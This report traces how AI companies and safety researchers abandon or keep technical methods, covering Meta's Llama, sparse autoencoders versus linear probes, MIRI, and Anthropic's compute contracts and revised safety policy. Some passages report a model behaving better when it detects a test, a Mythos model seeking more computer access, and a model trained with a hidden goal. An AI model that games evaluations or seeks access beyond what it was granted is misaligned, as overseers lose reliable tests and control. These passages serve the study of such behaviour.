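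Google's recovery took about two years. In March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first by a wide margin on LMArena, a public site where users compare the answers of unnamed models. In late 2026 Gemini 4 is among the strongest public models, alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Alphabet said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to the trade site PPC Land. The merger probably helped by combining staff and computers, but Google also had its own AI chips and more money than most of its rivals, and nobody can separate the effects of these causes.

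The older methods remained in use. DeepMind continued its work on proteins, for which Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### Meta gives up on Llama

Meta bet on large language models with open weights, which anyone could download and run. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 essay that openness was "the path forward" for AI, and that it would keep Meta from depending on a rival's technology and attract outside developers. By March 2025, people had downloaded the company's Llama models a billion times.

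Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of them ranked second on LMArena, but Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download later ranked 32nd. Meta denied training its models on the test questions. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the models came out, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit". Meta also announced a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but never released it.

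Zuckerberg changed course within about three months. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang then led a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta recruited researchers for it from rivals, with some pay packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some in the research laboratory LeCun had founded in 2013, but none in the new group.

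Meta's commitment to open weights weakened in steps. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Muse Spark, the new group's first model, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. Breaking this promise harmed existing users less than Tesla's broken promise harmed Hardware 3 owners, because anyone who had downloaded Llama could keep using it, though without the improvements they had expected.

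The results so far are mixed. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October 2026 and claimed state-of-the-art scores on agent tasks. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 44 points on its general index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though the firm had not scored Meta's strongest version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta has done better with users. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its Muse agent in six weeks. Eighteen months is a short time to rebuild a research group, and Google needed longer.

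### LeCun takes a different bet elsewhere

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after roughly 12 years as chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to build world models, systems that learn to predict how a situation will change, including in response to their own actions. He considers language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

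He has often supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly 2 million bytes a second, which comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is about as much data as the largest language models were trained on, and the child has learned how objects move without reading anything. The comparison is suggestive, but bytes are a poor measure of information, because most of what a child sees in one second is almost the same as in the second before.

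AMI's method predicts an abstract summary of what will happen, leaving out details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. In June 2026 Tech Times reported that new papers from LeCun's circle supported the theory behind this method but also showed that current models are brittle. Other researchers share his interest in world models. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes them as the next frontier for scientists who see too many limits in language models. Language models have progressed in mathematics and programming since 2025, so calling them a "dead end" in general seems too strong. It is still unclear whether they will be enough for robots.

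LeCun's departure let him and Meta each pursue the method they believed in, with money from their own backers, and Meta did not need to persuade him that he was wrong. No such split was possible at Cyc, where the scientist and the company were inseparable.

### What is cheap to change, and what is not

Intel needed several years and new equipment to move from one manufacturing process to the next. By contrast, a graphics processor that simulated a robot hand one week can train a language model the following week. Researchers who know how to run large training jobs can also move between projects, as OpenAI's robotics team did. However, some chips suit one kind of work better than another, and some specialists cannot retrain quickly.

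AI companies can also see and check their rivals' results quickly. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. By the end of February 2025 Google and Anthropic had reasoning models too, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had published both its method and its weights. Meta learned within days what users thought of Llama 4. Intel's directors had to rely largely on their own engineers' forecasts about 10 nanometres, whereas Zuckerberg could read a public ranking. Such rankings can mislead, as Meta's own submission showed, but they make it harder for a project's team to control what executives hear about it.

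Prestige is harder to transfer to a new research direction. DeepMind's reputation rested on its successes in games, and a lab known for original work gains little prestige from matching a competitor's chatbot. DeepMind and Google Brain merged only after a commercial shock and an order from Google's chief executive, even though both already had the technology.

OpenAI has retreated from its early commitment to open research. Its founders said in 2015 that they would encourage researchers to publish. After GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 with almost no technical detail, Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to favour open research, citing competition and safety. Outside developers may be slower to rely on a firm's promises after such a reversal, though this effect is hard to measure.

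Senior scientists' reputations may be the biggest obstacle to changing research direction. Yann LeCun at Meta had argued against relying on language models for years, so working on them would have meant abandoning a public position. Firms can replace such scientists, but Meta's spending in 2025 shows that this is expensive.

### The researchers who held on and were right

The people who built modern neural networks also persisted for decades while most of their field doubted them. Interest collapsed after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple networks. It revived in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and others showed how to train networks with several layers, and faded again in the 1990s as other methods did better on many problems. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a network in ImageNet, a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its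 error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. Google hired Hinton the following year, and Facebook, now Meta, hired LeCun.

In 2005, Hinton and LeCun, like Lenat, had spent many years on an approach that had many sceptics. But neural-network researchers competed on shared collections of handwriting, speech and photographs, so their failures were public. They also had partial successes. By the late 1990s, a system that used LeCun's networks was reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. The researchers could also name what they lacked, which was data and faster computers, and their results improved sharply once they had both. Lenat's Cyc grew from about a million entries to 30 million, but no public test showed what the additional entries had achieved.

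Their persistence also cost little. Most of them worked in universities on modest grants, and no factory or product line depended on their being right. A field risks little by letting a few people pursue an unpopular method for thirty years, and it gains if one of them succeeds. A company that puts all its researchers on that method risks much more.

Their success is weak evidence that persistence works in general, because it is subject to the same selection bias as other famous cases. Cyc is better documented than most failures, but even for Cyc, Liu had to reconstruct much of the story from archives.

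## How have AI safety researchers dropped or kept a method?

AI safety researchers also make technical bets, with far smaller budgets than chipmakers or carmakers. In 2023 and 2024, many of them bet on the sparse autoencoder, a tool for identifying the concepts a language model is using. A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on it, then cut the work back in March 2025 after a much simpler method outperformed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gave up its main research project in 2020 without testing it against a rival method.

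### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A neuron in a network produces a number that depends on the input. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could read a model by listing what makes each neuron fire. This would help with safety because a model's answers may not show that it is deceiving someone. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata recalls in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous one, in an image network, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

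The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. If each concept makes two neurons fire, a network of four neurons can hold six concepts, one for each possible pair, and 1,000 neurons could hold almost 500,000. This works only if few concepts are present at once. If all four neurons fire, the cause could be the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or 1–3 and 2–4, or 1–4 and 2–3.

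A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes the list of numbers inside the model, *x*, and converts it into a much longer list whose entries are nearly all zero. It then rebuilds the original numbers from the long list, giving *x̂*. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries),

where λ sets the price of each entry used. If neurons 1 and 2 fire together, the autoencoder could use one entry for each neuron or a single entry for the pair. Both rebuild the numbers perfectly, but the single entry costs λ instead of 2λ, so training favours the entry that matches the concept. Researchers call the entries features. They label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most.

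Researchers do not have to tell the autoencoder which concepts to look for, so it might reveal some they did not expect. But they have no list of the concepts a model actually uses, so they cannot check the features against the right answers.

### Two years of enthusiasm

The first results came from a very small language model. When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity*, its 2023 paper on the method, it wrote that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". If that was right, more money and computing would be enough to overcome it. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet, a commercial model, and found features for millions of concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge, according to the forum post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*. Google DeepMind trained autoencoders for its open Gemma models and released them. Tens of millions of dollars went into the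 wider field, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

Researchers mostly judged a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how well it rebuilt a language model's internal numbers with a given count of active features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that the results were worse than they looked. Replacing the model's own numbers with the rebuilt ones at only one layer usually made the model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage on a scale that hid this. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that converting the damage into computing power was difficult and that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". His team worked on SAEs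 for several more months before trying a different kind of measure.

### The test of March 2025

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability. They wanted to detect when a user was asking a model for something harmful, even if the request came inside a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safety training. The test prompts came from different collections than the training prompts and used jailbreaks that the training data did not contain. Some test prompts were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

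The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. Training it takes a set of labelled examples and very little computing. The autoencoder version did the same with the autoencoder's features, but used only one or a few of them. The team expected this version to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with thousands of weights could learn chance patterns in the training data, while a few real concepts should also apply to new prompts.

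The linear probe instead handled unfamiliar prompts better than the autoencoder features did. The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Trained on 4,046 examples, the linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

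The team also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt numbers to see what the autoencoder had lost. The probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it fell by 0.048, from 0.999 to about 0.95. At that lower score, the probe ranked a harmful prompt below a harmless one about once in 20 comparisons instead of once in 1,000. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

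The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of its best features for separating the two kinds of prompt seemed to detect question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this flaw and others like it, which also helped the linear probe. The comparison therefore understates the autoencoder's contribution, although other researchers had found similar flaws with simpler tools.

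Smith and colleagues, who worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They called their own result disheartening but said it was not enough by itself to justify the change. Other groups had reported similar failures when they used SAEs to detect concepts, remove dangerous knowledge or steer a model's behaviour, and the few successes were mostly in niche settings. They argued that if the method were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where it outperforms other methods. They kept SAEs as a tool and said they might return to the research if someone fixed the method's main problems.

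### Was the test fair?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the task did not test what people hoped autoencoders would do. Even a perfect autoencoder, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not produce a better detector than a linear probe. He thought the experiment tested whether a detector generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, which there had never been a strong reason to expect. He therefore argued that the failure should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole more than in autoencoders.

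Another commenter made the related point that the model's idea of harmful intent may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the prompts. A linear probe learns the labellers' idea directly, while an autoencoder might correctly find the model's. As a fairer test, the commenter suggested using autoencoders to predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse a request.

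These objections limit what can be concluded from the result about autoencoders as a scientific tool, but they do less to justify spending most of a team's time on autoencoders. Before the experiment, the team had predicted that the autoencoder would do better. Afterwards, it said it was less sure that even a perfect one should. Nanda answered that a method justified on practical grounds has to help with tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful requests is one of them. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but took the large gap as a sign that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts.

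### The turn to practical goals

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team went further and gave up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team made much slower progress on autoencoders than it could have, because it improved reconstruction scores instead of checking what the method could do. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said of the first half of 2024, "I honestly don't think I learned that much".

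The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then looks for a task on today's models to stand in for it. It tries the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they must either find a task that confirms what they think they have learned or deliberately choose to continue.

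The Google team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent, apparently because the model could tell that it was in a test. Researchers recorded the model's internal numbers on one prompt that described a test and one that described a real user, then subtracted one set from the other. Removing this difference while the model ran made it less likely to treat a prompt as a test, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The change might have pushed the model towards bad behaviour directly, though the Google team doubts this. Autoencoders did no better at the task, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions for this kind of steering.

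The team concluded that autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but that a probe or a simple subtraction works better when they already know the concept. Autoencoders have helped researchers uncover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model.

Some researchers think the team has overcorrected. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the new approach "quietly broken". The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and some of its members want more of it. But the team thinks the field already does plenty of this research because researchers enjoy it. On whether it was just giving up, the team wrote "Maybe?" and agreed that it had abandoned complete reverse-engineering. It still hopes AI will go well, and sees reverse-engineering as only one way to help.

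### Back to the neurons

The original reason for using autoencoders was that neurons were unreadable. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged that reason in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, the small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. One task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb.

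Arora and colleagues got nearly perfect results from circuits of about 200 neurons, as small as the circuits built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons used a layer's output after the model had mixed its neurons together. Arora's team read each neuron before the mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating how much each neuron mattered then closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. They point out that researchers had left this comparison out of recent work on circuits. For some tasks, researchers had been training a second network, which takes a lot of computation, without checking whether the original model's neurons would do.

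The method also worked on a two-step question. To give the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with clear roles, including a group for Texas. Suppressing that group made the model output the capital of another state. However, they say a fairly complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

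Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the broadest claim, estimating that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative firing are counted separately, and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In Anthropic's 2023 study, which used a very small model and older tools, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for readability. Cammarata also re-examined the image network that started the worry. Its last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable, but after the network was retrained with ordinary design improvements and the same size and data, at least 99 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

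*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from Goodfire, found that switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activity raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. As the Gemma 3 models grew, the share of neurons they needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number needed for each word or part of a word, which is what someone trying to read a model has to deal with, was about 20 times as high in the largest model as in the smallest.

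In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. By the old standard, which considered only what makes a neuron fire, this neuron mixes unrelated subjects, but its effect is the same each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

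Researchers have nonetheless continued to work on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them "a valuable tool" for studying worrying behaviour in its models, but reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar. Anthropic's fellows therefore trained an autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole reply instead of on those for each word. An AI judge preferred its features as a full description of the reply 77 percent of the time, but they were worse at telling one reply from another.

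Anthropic has also used the method to examine aggressive actions by its Mythos model, such as trying to get more access to the computer it was running on. The autoencoder showed that features for security risks and unsafe code were active. But when the researchers suppressed them, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise what it should not do. The labels were roughly right, but the researchers could not predict from them what suppressing the features would do.

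Google DeepMind narrowed its use of the method to discovery, while Anthropic kept it and changed how it works. Both now use it alongside probes and steering, and Anthropic also uses models that describe another model's internal activity in plain English. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects no single tool to dominate, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

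### MIRI stops without a rival

MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, worked for years on mathematical theories of how an ideal reasoning machine should behave. In 2017 it began a new programme to find a way of building AI without gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment used to train almost all modern neural networks, hoping that people could understand such a system from the start. In 2018 it decided to keep most of its results private by default because it feared that publishing them might speed up the development of dangerous AI.

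In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote in the institute's annual update that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's own work, the difficulty of the problem or a mistake in the theory, but he thought progress was too slow given how soon powerful AI might arrive. The project had lasted less than four years.

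MIRI had nothing ready to replace it and spent some time looking for a new plan. In January 2024 it announced that its priorities would be policy first, public communication second and research third. Its leaders had concluded that technical work was very unlikely to make advanced AI safe in time, so they wanted governments to agree to halt its development. The researchers on its older mathematical programme left that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in a book for the public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

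Critics have questioned MIRI's work at each stage. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 but expressed strong reservations about its technical research. After 2018, people deciding where to donate complained that they could not assess work they were not allowed to see. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky was too confident of failure and underrated how much researchers could learn from experiments on weaker systems.

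MIRI's setback only weakly supports its later pessimism, since Soares acknowledged that his team might have been at fault. MIRI's leaders had other reasons for pessimism, including how quickly AI companies were advancing. Outsiders cannot judge whether they stopped at the right time, because the results remained private.

Self-justification explains this case poorly. Yudkowsky and Soares had backed the project from the beginning, yet they ended it and said so publicly. They believed they had limited time, which made each further year on a doubtful method a greater loss. MIRI also had no customers or product, and its donors supported the aim of safe AI more than any particular method.

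### Evidence or fashion?

Google DeepMind's team could change course easily. Eight people signed the March 2025 post, and their skills in working with a model's internal numbers were just as useful for probes and steering. They could also compare their method with a linear probe, while Cyc's researchers had no similar check for most of the project's forty years. The Google team published its negative result although it had helped popularise the method, and other laboratories' failures made the result easier to believe.

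Fashion probably explains the size of the original investment in autoencoders better than it explains the retreat. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had put too much into them, and in December 2025 the team admitted that interpretability researchers, themselves included, had a "strong bias" towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques. Cammarata gives a more specific example. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which an image network seemed to hide information about cars among neurons for dogs. It became standard evidence for superposition, but Cammarata now thinks they misread it. It was the only such circuit they showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

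The return to neurons could become a fashion too. Cammarata's essay spread widely in October, and it was published by Goodfire, a company whose business is interpretability. But Arora and colleagues had reported their result nine months before the essay, on a test that Marks and others had designed for autoencoder circuits. Researchers are also comparing neurons early on with classifiers trained on labelled examples, which take little compute to train. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods do, but the neurons were usually worse than the classifiers at detecting harmful text.

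## What makes it hard for an AI lab to revise its scaling or safety commitments?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team could cut back its work on autoencoders in 2025 because almost nothing else depended on them. Far more depends on scaling. Anthropic has computing contracts that run until 2045, and in November 2026 it sold shares to investors who expect it to keep growing. AI labs have also promised to hold back, or to spend heavily on safety, if their models become dangerous. They meant those promises to be hard to change, but they have changed or broken several.

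### What rests on Anthropic's computing contracts

The accounts Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public list $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in the version dated 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this within twelve months of the end of September 2026, and about $452 billion before the end of 2030. Two weeks earlier, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported a lower total from the first version, along with a plan for Anthropic to set up its own data centres. The two totals probably cover different contracts, but either is enormous for a company whose 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026).

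Customers have made no matching commitment. They can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out, and most of them pay by usage. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure took 48 percent of revenue. For the next year's $70.7 billion to take the same share, revenue would have to reach

70.7 / 0.48 ≈ 147 billion dollars.

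Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter, so it would have to triple. That is plausible, since revenue had grown almost fifteenfold over the previous year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that growth slowed in the third quarter.

Anthropic reported about $131 billion in cash in October and expects to keep about $117 billion from its public share sale and the private sale alongside it, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Together, these sums would cover the first year's bill three times over, but only a little more than half of what falls due by the end of 2030.

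Some of Anthropic's suppliers now also own shares in it. Broadcom provides it with computing equipment, has offered to lend it money for some of that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares on 20 November. Google bought about $10 billion. If Anthropic decided it needed less computing, it would reduce its own shareholders' income. Intel's deals with Brookfield and Apollo similarly tied its factories to its investors.

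These contracts leave Anthropic free to train a different kind of model on the same chips, but they make it much harder to act on a conclusion that good AI needs far less computing than the labs have ordered.

The share price is another obstacle. The Associated Press reported that investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. That is 38 times its annualized second-quarter revenue, a price that assumes a lot of growth. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion, though the co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent. An executive who began to suspect that larger models were no longer worth the money would have a strong reason to wait for one more result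 before changing course. The payroll matters less than the contracts, since revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year.

### The evidence for scaling, and the doubters

So far the bet is succeeding. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost 160 percent of its revenue in 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 it made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million. Its models are also improving faster. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. After studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

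Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI systems helping with the research. This complicates the case for betting on computing power. Scaling produced the AI assistants, and they need many chips to run, so supporters of scaling can fairly credit it with some of the acceleration. But faster progress at Anthropic does not by itself show that the next tenfold increase in training compute will be worth its price.

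In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He gave the speed of AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. Erdil put the chance of a runaway improvement that takes AI past every human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent.

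Erdil forecasts a slower path, which does not imply that scaling fails, whereas LeCun argues that language models are a dead end. But a slower path still matters to a company whose bills fall due on fixed dates. If full automation comes in 2040, Anthropic will have had to find about $452 billion a decade earlier from selling systems that can do only part of people's work. Its orders could therefore be too large even if scaling works.

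A fair test of the bet would vary only the computing power and keep the kind of model the same. If a lab trained two successive generations, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, and neither did noticeably better on long, unfamiliar tasks even after reasoning training, that would be strong evidence against the bet. One late model or one weak quarter would show very little. If a rival matched the best models with a tenth of the computing power, scaling might still improve models, but the computing contracts would look like a mistake. Many investors feared this in January 2025, after DeepSeek published its reasoning model, yet the best Chinese open-weight models are still some months behind the leading American ones.

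### Founders who cannot be outvoted

Public shareholders could not make Anthropic change course. A company owned by the co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, and new shares cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders at the company.

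The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a second special share, which its trustees use to elect a majority of the board. The trustees include their chair, who heads a global health charity, and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. That could let them make a costly change. If they decided that a model was too dangerous to release, the shares might fall by a third, and at an ordinary company the directors might lose their seats before anyone knew whether the decision was right. Mark Zuckerberg, who also controls a majority of his company's votes, replaced Meta's AI leadership within about three months of the poor reception of Llama 4.

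The same protection can let a founder persist in a mistake. Zuckerberg's votes also let Meta lose more than $60 billion on virtual reality while investors complained, and no lender or outside owner could stop Lenat from continuing with Cyc. Technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. This seems to favour founder control, but investors mostly accept such terms from companies they badly want to own, and three years is too short to show whether a founder gave up a failing method in time.

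The trust might supply the missing check. Mowshowitz doubts it. He describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. The terms are hard to verify because the trust agreement was not public when the pseudonymous writer loops described the arrangement in October (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

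Voting control lets the founders ignore a falling share price but not a $70.7 billion bill, so it probably gives them more freedom over which models to release than over how much computing to pay for.

### From a pause to a plan

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The company publicly committed to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe this commitment as part of a scheme for keeping risk at an acceptable level.

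Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety goals, and risk reports with provision for external review. By July, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument has some force, because if one of four equally advanced labs stops for a year, the others build the dangerous system almost as soon, and the most cautious lab has less say in how they do it. The company has kept to this position since. Mowshowitz interprets its share-sale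 filing to mean that it will not slow down alone.

However, Anthropic already had competitors when it promised to pause. If competition justifies withdrawing the pause, it also justified making the pause conditional from the start. The company's defenders point out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers did not make similar commitments. Critics answer that its employees had presented the pause as firm. Both can be true, since few people read a reservation clause as closely as the main promise. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes the harshest version of the criticism, arguing that the pause was the only commitment in the policy that bound the company.

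A firm's usual mistake with a technical method is to keep it too long, so anything that makes the method easier to revise tends to help. Making a promise to stop easier to revise weakens it, because a lab makes such a promise expecting that the people in charge will want to carry on when the condition arrives. They will have customers waiting and contracts to pay. Anthropic's obligations of $70.7 billion a year come to about $18 billion every three months, which it owes whether or not it trains anything, although it could use the machines to serve customers. If the people in charge can also rewrite the promise at that moment, it hardly restrains them.

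Some revision is still necessary, because the thresholds set in 2023 were guesses about abilities that nobody had seen. A lab may learn that its test measures the wrong thing, in which case keeping it would be foolish. It may also find that it is about to fail a good test, which is the situation the promise was meant for. Anthropic gave a different reason for its revision, saying that what had changed was how little its competitors were willing to promise.

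### A threshold that is also a business plan

One threshold in the rewritten policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years of ordinary progress in a single year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost would also meet it, though Anthropic says such a model is not close.

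Anthropic had been near the threshold for months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR saw the unredacted version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. The uncertainty, as wide as 1.1 to 2.9, is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

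On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. In the third version it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

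Anthropic deserves some credit for basing its decision on a forecast. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a lab that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders cannot check the decision, because Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it withheld some of its forecasts from METR's published assessment.

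Crossing the threshold did not halt any work. The policy calls for Anthropic to keep records of its critical development work, use AI to look for security threats and bad behaviour by insiders, and report on its progress. These goals are easier to check than a general promise to be careful. One of them, an automated system for finding ways past Anthropic's own safeguards, was due by January 2027, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records it as complete in October 2026. But Anthropic set both the goal and the deadline, and it also judged whether it had met them.

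The company also wants to build the capability that the threshold measures. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A lab cannot easily treat reaching a threshold as a warning under its safety policy when it presents the same event to investors as progress.

### OpenAI's twenty percent

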